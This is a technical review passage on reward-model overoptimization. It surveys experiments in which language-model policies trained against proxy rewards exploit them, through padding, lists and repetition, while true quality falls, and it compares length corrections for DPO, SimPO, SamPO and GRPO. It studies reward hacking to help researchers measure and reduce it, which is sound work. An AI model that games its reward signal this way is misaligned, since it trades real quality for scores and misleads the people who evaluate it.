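| Peak in the example | $d = 2$, KL = 4 | $d = 4.5$, KL = 20 |
| Gold gain there | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Gain back to zero | $d = 4$, KL = 16 | $d = 12.2$, KL = 148 |

In the best-of-n example, choosing the best of about 147 answers gives a KL divergence of 4. Choosing the best of 22,000 raises it to 9 and lowers the gold gain to 0.75, so the extra sampling removes a quarter of the improvement.

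The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. Researchers have since fitted similar curves to DPO, which has no separate proxy reward model.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more preference pairs also raised the gold score and delayed its fall, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of pairs helped, even though training four times on the same pairs did not.

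Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This experiment doesn't support the assumption in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, although it compared only two sizes, both small by current standards.

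PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL values are not comparable across methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like early stopping. The policy stopped drifting sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise. If gold scores and noise have equal variance, a two-point gain in proxy score brings a one-point gain in gold score on average. The gold score still never falls, so such noise can't explain the drop. They attribute most of it to answers unlike any on which the proxy was trained. Their example is a proxy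 that keeps rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

### The same curve with human judges

Dubois and colleagues at Stanford used human judges in place of the gold model. Sixteen screened crowdworkers labelled pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama on those labels to make a reward model. They then optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers). Crowdworkers compared the resulting answers with those from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The human win rate rose with the proxy reward up to a point and then fell.

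The paper plots win rate against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, and its main text doesn't give the size of the fall in win rate. Two other results give a rough idea of it. Best-of-16 (KL divergence of 1.8 nats) won 51% of human comparisons and best-of-1,024 (5.9 nats) won 50.7%, against 44% for the SFT model. Sampling 64 times as many answers therefore produced no improvement that people could detect, which suggests that win rate peaked early.

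The group then tried to reproduce the fall in win rate with simulated annotators. The win rate fell when they used all 13 annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, but not when a single GPT-4 prompt was the only annotator. They suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to overoptimize. Measured against a majority vote, single human judgements had an error rate of 0.35, compared with 0.1 for GPT-4. A researcher who tested only with the more consistent GPT-4 labels would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

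Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even without label noise. Noise does seem to make the true reward peak earlier in optimization, and human labels are always noisy.

### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should leave fewer errors for a policy to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues at Cambridge and University College London tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They first reproduced the OpenAI curves using only open materials. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the proxies on answers to 46,000 prompts, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped.

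Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on identical data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimisation uses the average, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose, in an invented example, that four proxies give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a better answer 1.5. The bad answer has a mean of 2, so mean optimisation picks it. Its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves 0. The better answer scores 1.5 under both conservative methods, so both pick it.

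Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the two conservative methods showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise, while mean optimization overoptimized when the labels were noisy. They report that ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Win rates are easier to interpret, because a percentage change in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero is. With noisy labels, all three kinds of ensemble beat single proxies on about 58% of prompts, as measured by gold score. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble won on 74%.

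PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative ensembles overoptimized less than single proxies but still overoptimized. A penalty of 0.01 prevented this with no visible loss in performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles therefore have an advantage, because a strong penalty also blocks useful changes.

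The KL divergence axis in the PPO plots runs to 150, but the plotted value is the average of half the squared log ratio instead of the log ratio itself. If the log ratio covers whole answers, a value of 150 corresponds to a true KL divergence of at most about 17 nats. The PPO policies may therefore be closer to the starting model than the axis suggests.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, reported a less optimistic result. They used preference labels from people instead of a gold model. They added no artificial noise, but their data reflected any tastes the labellers shared. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained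 separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

On the two tasks with preference pairs (Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue), accuracy on held-out pairs varied by less than a percentage point among reward models of the same size. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of the same 16 answers more than half the time. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data therefore differed widely in the answers they ranked highest, which are the ones that matter under optimisation.

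Ensembles of reward models helped, especially those with separate pretraining. In best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by single 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining, as scored by a larger reward model trained on the same data. But n went only to 64, which limits the KL divergence from the SFT model to 3.2 nats. PPO moved the policy much further from the SFT model, and the larger reward model's scores then began to fall while training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

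Even in the better ensembles, all members shared some errors. In helpful dialogue, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers in the human data contained lists. After PPO against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models trained on the same pairs tend to extrapolate in the same wrong direction once answers differ from those pairs. Their scores then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

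This probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly flipped labels favour no particular kind of answer, so the members of an ensemble don't learn a shared error from them, as they can when labellers prefer lists or long answers. Coste and colleagues' proxies all shared their pretraining, which was the weaker arrangement in the Google experiments, so their success suggests that the test was easier more than that the method was better.

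Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out in proposing a more lightweight way to estimate uncertainty. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to reduce these demands, including putting several scoring layers on one shared model, using small LoRA additions, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. These methods make ensembles more practical for a university group, but they keep the shared pretraining that made the Google ensembles less diverse.

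### Overoptimization is not always about length

Overoptimization and length exploitation often occur together. Coste and colleagues asked a PPO policy trained on a single proxy reward model for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated, with small variations, that the airport was a major hub for many airlines. They conclude that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that in other InstructGPT experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

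Quality can also fall without responses getting longer. Under best-of-n with the same single proxy, the answer to the Seattle question was short and included an irrelevant claim about a direct flight from San Francisco. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. A length correction would have missed both failures, and it might have hidden the second by favoring shorter summaries.

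Answers can also get longer while people still prefer them. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-16 answers averaged 570 characters against 278 for the SFT model, and crowdworkers preferred them more often. Some of that preference may reflect the crowdworkers' own liking for longer answers, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in the gold score alone how much length contributed. They would have to compare gold scores among answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did for the training reward.

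### When the gold model shares the bias

The gold-and-proxy design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human preferences. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. It matters for length bias because the gold model may itself favor long responses more than people do.

Suppose a policy adds 100 tokens of padding, which lowers the real quality of an answer by 0.2. The proxy adds 0.01 per token regardless of content, and the gold model adds 0.006. (These numbers are invented too.)

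| | Effect of quality | Bonus for length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Gold model | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Real quality | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The measured gap between proxy and gold is 0.4, but the gap between proxy and real quality is 1.0. The gold curve is still rising even though the answers are getting worse. If the gold model had the same bonus as the proxy, the experiment would detect no problem.

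The gold model in the Cambridge study may share a length bias with the proxies trained on its labels. It comes from AlpacaFarm, where the human annotators preferred longer answers. If the proxies learned the same preference, the gold model would reward the policy for exploiting it. The gold model did give low scores to the long, repetitive PPO answers, so it is more likely to fail to penalize moderate padding.

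The Google experiments offer a more direct check because they used two evaluators: the large reward model, trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and PaLM 2, a general language model prompted to act as a judge and not trained on those data. PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking under PPO. The large reward model had therefore understated the problem, and PaLM 2 may have understated it too if it also favours longer responses. Conversely, a gold model that penalises length too heavily would make harmless increases in length look like damage.

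Gold models can be wrong about much more than length. One of OpenAI's test questions is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers, "A sponge", had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and it scored 0.55. Coste and colleagues consider the answers from their conservative ensembles strong, but one of those answers puts Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. So a gold curve that doesn't fall is weak evidence that the answers are good.

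### Does the curve appear with current reward models?

Reward models have improved a great deal since these experiments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, whose average scores on seven reward-model benchmarks range from 70.9 for the smallest to 88.6 for the best. These benchmarks mostly test how well a model ranks prepared answers, rather than answers from a policy optimized against it. Gold-score curves with one of these models as the proxy are hard to find. Researchers also use them as the gold model. For example, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) labels training pairs with Skywork-Reward-V2, but it measures how accurately new reward models learn those labels, not overoptimization.

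*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the OpenAI study. It trains 0.6-billion-parameter proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with clean and noisy labels, and samples 8,192 answers per prompt, which allows a KL divergence of up to about 8 nats. The highest gold gain along each optimisation path grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data still helps, but slowly. The highest point on a path can be its last, so this measure doesn't establish that gold scores fall afterwards.

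*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) replaces the gold model with human ratings of 1,600 summaries and uses an older Skywork model, v0.2, as the proxy. Adding a second-order term, which lets the predicted curve bend, cut the error in predicting human ratings by 27%, so the gains may already be nonlinear after very little optimisation. The experiment covers too little optimisation to locate a peak.

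The clearest recent example of a gold score rising and then falling comes from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses a different type of reward. The policy earns its reward by meeting the items on a written checklist, and a separate benchmark supplies the gold score. In the medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, which implies a final gold score of about 28%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Recent models are still subject to overoptimization, although these results don't show how soon it would begin with a strong learned reward model.

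The GRPO runs that doubled the length of Qwen3's answers are closer to that case because they used a 2025 Skywork reward model. But the 4-billion-parameter policy improved on one benchmark and got worse on another, so it is unclear whether the policy had passed its peak.

Recent theory gives reasons to doubt that the same curve appears everywhere. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies problems with checkable answers, so it needs no gold model. The effect of drawing more samples depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the very highest reward scores. If correct answers do, more sampling keeps helping. If the scores of incorrect answers vary widely, a few may outscore every correct answer, and accuracy eventually falls.

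A small worked model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the initial rise in true reward isn't guaranteed either. When the proxy overrated bad answers that were rare at the start, selection raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10. When the proxy's largest error was on an answer that was already common, true reward fell from the beginning. For length, this means a reward model that overrates only extremely long answers may be useful until the policy begins to produce them. If the SFT model already pads many of its answers and the reward model favours padding, optimisation could do harm from the first step.

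## How DPO exploits length without a separate reward model

Gao and colleagues attributed most overoptimization to answers unlike any in the proxy reward model's training data. PPO keeps producing such answers because the policy generates new ones at every step. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without generating new answers or using a separate reward model that could be exploited.

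In the preference data that Park and colleagues used, chosen answers were only a few tokens longer than rejected ones, yet DPO roughly doubled answer length.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on each dataset with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each policy. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the answers grew longer as it fell. Many were far outside the range of lengths in the training pairs. At the time, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's open leaderboard used DPO, and Park and colleagues suspected that many of them had the same problem.

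### Length and the implicit reward

To find the cause, the Stanford group computed DPO's implicit reward for answers in the preference data and for answers the policy had written itself. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO fails much as PPO does, because in both methods a reward that looks unbiased on familiar answers becomes biased on unfamiliar ones.

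Part of that result, however, follows from the implicit reward being a sum of one log ratio per token. When the policy samples the tokens, the log ratio is positive on average, because the policy mostly samples tokens whose probability has gone up in training. (At each position the average is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative.) Suppose it averages 0.05 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer of 100 tokens then has an expected implicit reward of 0.5, and one of 200 tokens has 1.0, even if the policy has learned nothing about length. This doesn't hold for answers the policy didn't write, so the correlation can disappear there. The contrast between the two sets of answers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The doubling in length doesn't depend on that contrast.

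### A length penalty inside DPO

With PPO, a researcher can subtract a length penalty from the reward. DPO has no explicit reward to subtract it from, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective from which DPO follows and worked through the derivation again. They start with

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

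where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is the price of each token. This is the usual objective with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$, so the solution has the usual form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward moves the penalty to the other side, where its sign changes:

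$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The $Z(x)$ term cancels, as it does in ordinary DPO. The length terms do not cancel unless the two answers are equally long. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

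The length term has a plus sign, even though this seems to credit long chosen answers, because $r$ is the reward behind the labellers' choices, including any preference they have for length. The term accounts for that preference, so the policy has to learn only the rest. If the labellers' reward is quality plus 0.01 per token, setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 leaves only quality for the policy to learn. With $\alpha$ at zero, the policy learns both quality and the preference for length, and with $\alpha$ at 0.02, it learns to write shorter answers than the reference model at equal quality.

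The term also changes how hard each pair pushes on the policy. In DPO, the weight on a pair is one minus the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the weights become:

| Chosen length minus rejected length | Ordinary DPO | With the plus sign | With a minus sign |
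|---|---|---|---|
| +100 tokens | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −100 tokens | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With the plus sign, at the start of training, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one gets 2.7 times as much weight as a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer.

The last column matters because the formula has been published with both signs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) prints it with a plus. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of DPO variants, prints it with a minus, subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the implicit reward. The resulting loss corresponds to an objective that rewards the policy for every extra token, even though subtracting seems the natural way to penalize length. The paper's experiments use a different length correction, so the sign does not affect its results, but anyone copying the formula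 could train a wordier model.

### What the penalty achieved

The regularized policies wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model, but they stayed much closer to its lengths than ordinary DPO did. GPT-4 compared their answers with the chosen answers in the datasets. At the same $\beta$, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, shortening them without a clear drop in win rate is a good result.

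The larger gains that Park and colleagues report come from a comparison at matched length. Regularized policies with a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, and improved on its win rate by nearly 20% on dialogue and nearly 15% on summaries. The ordinary policy in this comparison kept its answers short only because a high $\beta$ held it close to the reference model, which blocks useful changes along with padding. So the figures show that a length penalty is a much better way to get short answers than a high $\beta$. They don't show a gain of that size over DPO at its best. (Repeating the work would take some guessing, because the paper gives $\alpha$ for the summaries as 0.05 in one section and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another.)

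The policies in that comparison produced responses of similar length but had quite different KL divergences from the reference model. Response length is therefore distinct from how far a policy has moved, and limiting KL divergence is a poor way to limit length.

Experiments with the length penalty may also explain why DPO stopped improving early in training on the dialogue data, where the original DPO paper found that it reached its best win rate within a few hundred steps. Park and colleagues trained two policies on these data for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, one with ordinary DPO and one with the length penalty, and tested them at intervals. Within the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO's win rate peaked, and its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its answer length and KL divergence kept rising afterwards. The regularized policy's answers hardly lengthened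 at first, and its win rate improved steadily. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Their explanation is that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which raises the judge's scores, and never learns the harder features of a good answer. This fits the timing, but the regularized policy also moved much more slowly, so it may have kept improving partly because it had not yet moved far enough to decline.

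### Overoptimization without a reward model

A larger study followed from an overlapping group, with Park among its authors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies on the Reddit summaries with three losses, three sizes of Pythia (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven values of $\beta$. The losses differ in what they do with the gap between the two implicit rewards:

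- DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, without limit.
- IPO (identity preference optimization) squares the distance between the gap and a fixed target, so overshooting costs as much as falling short.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops pushing once the gap exceeds a set margin.

The researchers measured KL divergence and had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. At low $\beta$, most policies did best after 25% of a single training epoch and then got worse. IPO declined less than the other two, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the highest KL divergence and began to decline almost immediately. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy hardly mattered for PPO. Larger reward models did help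 PPO, however, and in DPO the policy is also the reward model.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, the form of their best-of-n formula, fits about as well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of Gao and colleagues' two formulas DPO follows.

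A researcher also can't easily tell from the training statistics when the win rate peaks, and has to sample answers and have them compared. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs both had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy seemed weakly linked to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The link vanished among models of the same size.

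To see how much of this was due to length, Rafailov and colleagues then regressed the log ratio of each policy's own answers on their length. Length explained far more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the policy had moved only a little from the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature available. Their measure has the same built-in link between length and log ratio as the measure in the earlier Stanford paper, so the absolute values mean little. The difference between model sizes is more informative, because there is no obvious reason for that link to be so much stronger in the smallest model.

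Length regularization did not remove the decline. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and over part of the range the regularized policies did worse than ordinary DPO. The researchers think the penalty may even have aggravated overoptimization, although it did raise length-corrected win rates. Some of them had proposed the penalty themselves, so they had little reason to understate how well it worked. Length accounts for only part of the damage from overoptimization in DPO.

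### A loss with too many solutions

Rafailov and colleagues trace the remainder to the loss, which does not specify a single best policy. They give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. One labeller preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is at its lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to the third answer, which no labeller saw.

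Real datasets resemble this example because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so even a large dataset compares only a minute fraction of them. The loss depends only on differences between compared answers. A policy can therefore lower the probability of answers in the data without changing these differences, and move the freed probability to answers outside the data. The paper proves that, under conditions that contradictory labels can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to such answers.

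To check that this happens in practice, the researchers built a toy problem in which a small network chooses one of three actions at each step, much as a language model chooses tokens. They trained it on the preferred sequence of a single pair, then applied each of the three losses. All three lowered the probability of both sequences in the pair and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it.

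If a PPO policy begins to write a new kind of answer, the reward model scores it, perhaps wrongly, and the KL penalty applies to it. In DPO, $\beta$ acts only through the answers in the dataset. An answer three times as long as any of those never enters the loss, so nothing in training penalizes it.

This explains how probability can reach unseen answers, but not why long ones gain so much of it. The loss would be just as low if the probability went to short unseen answers. Many solutions minimize the loss, and the one training finds must depend on how the network generalizes from the pairs and on how the loss treats answers of different lengths.

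### Sums over tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO would depend on length even if labellers had no length preference, because its implicit reward sums one term per token.

Suppose training has raised the log probability of every token by 0.05 in both the chosen and rejected answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their implicit rewards are 1.0 and 0.5, and the predicted preference for the chosen answer is 0.62. Swapping the lengths lowers it to 0.38. Although every token's log probability rose by the same amount, the loss treats the first pair as partly learned and the second as a mistake. Lu and colleagues call these overestimated and underestimated rewards.

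They argue that the overestimated pairs dominate training and so make the policy verbose, but the mathematics is less one-sided. The update also sums over tokens, so a long answer moves the policy more than a short one. But a pair that the policy seems to have learned receives less weight, which works in the opposite direction. The sum also has no built-in preference for long answers, because a long rejected answer gets a larger push down just as a long chosen answer gets a larger push up. It is more likely to magnify a length bias already in the pairs, which could help explain how a difference of a few tokens in the data becomes a doubling in the output.

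Their experiment shows a large effect. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, one in which the chosen answer was longer and one in which it was shorter. They fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on each subset and on the full dataset. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. The model averaged 49.7 before preference training.

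| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen answers lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0.

The group's correction, SamPO, counts the tokens in the shorter of the two answers, samples that many at random from each, and adds up the log ratios of only the sampled tokens. Both implicit rewards then have the same number of terms. Training with SamPO on the same pairs, in which the chosen answer was shorter, did not cause the collapse, so the data alone cannot have caused it. But the model only matched its starting score of 49.7, so training on these pairs did not improve it.

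DPO's implicit reward contains every token because the KL-penalised objective requires it. SamPO changes this reward, so it no longer solves the original problem exactly, whereas Park and colleagues kept the derivation and added an explicit penalty. On average, SamPO's random sample gives the mean log ratio per token multiplied by the length of the shorter answer. The SamPO researchers also tried a version without sampling, which multiplied the mean log ratio by the average length of the pair. It gave shorter answers than SamPO but a lower length-controlled win rate, 14.5% against 17.6%.

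### Dividing by length

SimPO, from Princeton and the University of Virginia, takes the average over tokens instead of the sum, and drops the reference model altogether. An answer's reward is $\beta$ times its average log probability per token, and the chosen answer must beat the rejected one by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

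Without a reference model, an answer's log probability must be divided by its length. If each token has a log probability of −1, a 200-token answer totals −200 and a 100-token answer −100. To rank the longer answer first when it is the chosen one, training on totals would have to raise its probability enormously. Dividing by length gives both answers an average of −1, so neither starts with an advantage. DPO avoids most of this difficulty because the reference model also gives long answers low probabilities, which cancel in the ratio.

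Meng and colleagues tested SimPO without its division by answer length. On Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below ordinary DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. They also measured the rank correlation between the length of held-out answers and their average log probability under each model. It was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's value. By this measure, DPO already corrects for some of the length bias, and SimPO corrects for more.

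SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, although one might expect them to be shorter. With Mistral, answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 914 characters for the SFT model, 1,477 after DPO and 1,868 after SimPO. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the correlation does not fully reflect output length.

The SimPO paper describes the method's length exploitation as minimal, mainly because its win rate is consistently higher with length control than without. That holds in three of the four settings, but in the fourth the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%. Ordinary DPO's win rate is higher with length control in all four. SimPO's length-controlled scores are clearly better than DPO's, which is good evidence that its answers are better but poor evidence that they stopped getting longer.

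Lu and colleagues trained all these methods themselves, so the methods can be compared under one set of conditions. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on 256 prompts for Pythia 2.8B and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Tülu 2. Average length in tokens is in brackets.

| | Pythia, dialogue | Pythia, summaries | Tülu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% (250) | 61.0% (54) | 15.0% (372) |
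| Length-regularized DPO | 69.0% (246) | 58.1% (47) | 13.4% (250) |
| SimPO | 78.9% (15) | 33.3% (32) | 7.8% (336) |
| SamPO | 82.8% (113) | 65.7% (70) | 17.6% (339) |

None of the corrections works reliably. The length penalty made Tülu 2's answers slightly shorter than the SFT model's 262 tokens, as intended, but barely shortened the dialogues on which Park and colleagues had developed it. (The table gives the same figure, 246.28 tokens, for an unrelated method, so the dialogue entry may be a copying error.) SamPO more than halved the length of the dialogues but lengthened the summaries. SimPO made dialogue answers too short, at 15 tokens on average. Where the dataset's answer offered to provide some links, SimPO's was "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's dialogue answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a judge that generally favors longer answers can also reward answers for being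 too short.

Hyperparameters probably account for some of this variation. Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that the length penalty beat ordinary DPO on Mistral, with length-controlled win rates of 17.4% and 15.1%. It also produced shorter answers. The starting model matters too. When Lu and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, average length barely changed, from 421 tokens to 422. They suggest that Meta's extensive preference training had already stabilised it.

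In a larger test, the same group fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 480,000 preference pairs, and 30 annotators judged whether its answers to difficult questions were acceptable. They accepted 70% of answers from the SFT model, 72% after DPO and 78% after SamPO. In role-play, DPO did slightly worse than the SFT model. The annotators did not rate length, so the result is better evidence about quality than about verbosity, but it makes it unlikely that SamPO's advantage comes only from the use of an automatic judge.

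The cleanest measurement of dividing by length comes from Zhao and colleagues, who kept DPO's reference model and changed nothing else except $\beta$, which they tuned again. Each implicit reward becomes an average log ratio per token:

$$r^{\mathrm{LN}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for three epochs on pairs of its own answers, ranked by an open reward model. Length normalization cut the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 from 2,169 characters to 1,942, about a tenth, while the raw win rate stayed at 42%. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and from 57.8% to 61.4% with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The effect is modest but worthwhile, and length normalization gave the largest average improvement of the components added to DPO one at a time.

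The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training recipes in full, trained Tülu 2 with ordinary DPO. Lu and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version went from 262 tokens per answer after SFT to 382 after DPO. For Tülu 3 (2024), Ai2 also adopted length-normalized DPO.

### When dividing by length causes the growth

In GRPO, the same division can make answers longer. The original loss divides each answer's advantage (its score relative to the other answers to the same prompt) by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore takes a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. Among correct answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. Training therefore favours short correct answers but puts little pressure on the policy to shorten wrong ones. Liu and colleagues analysed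 this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed removing the division. Ai2's Olmo 3 (2025) also avoids it by giving every token in a batch equal weight in its reinforcement-learning loss.

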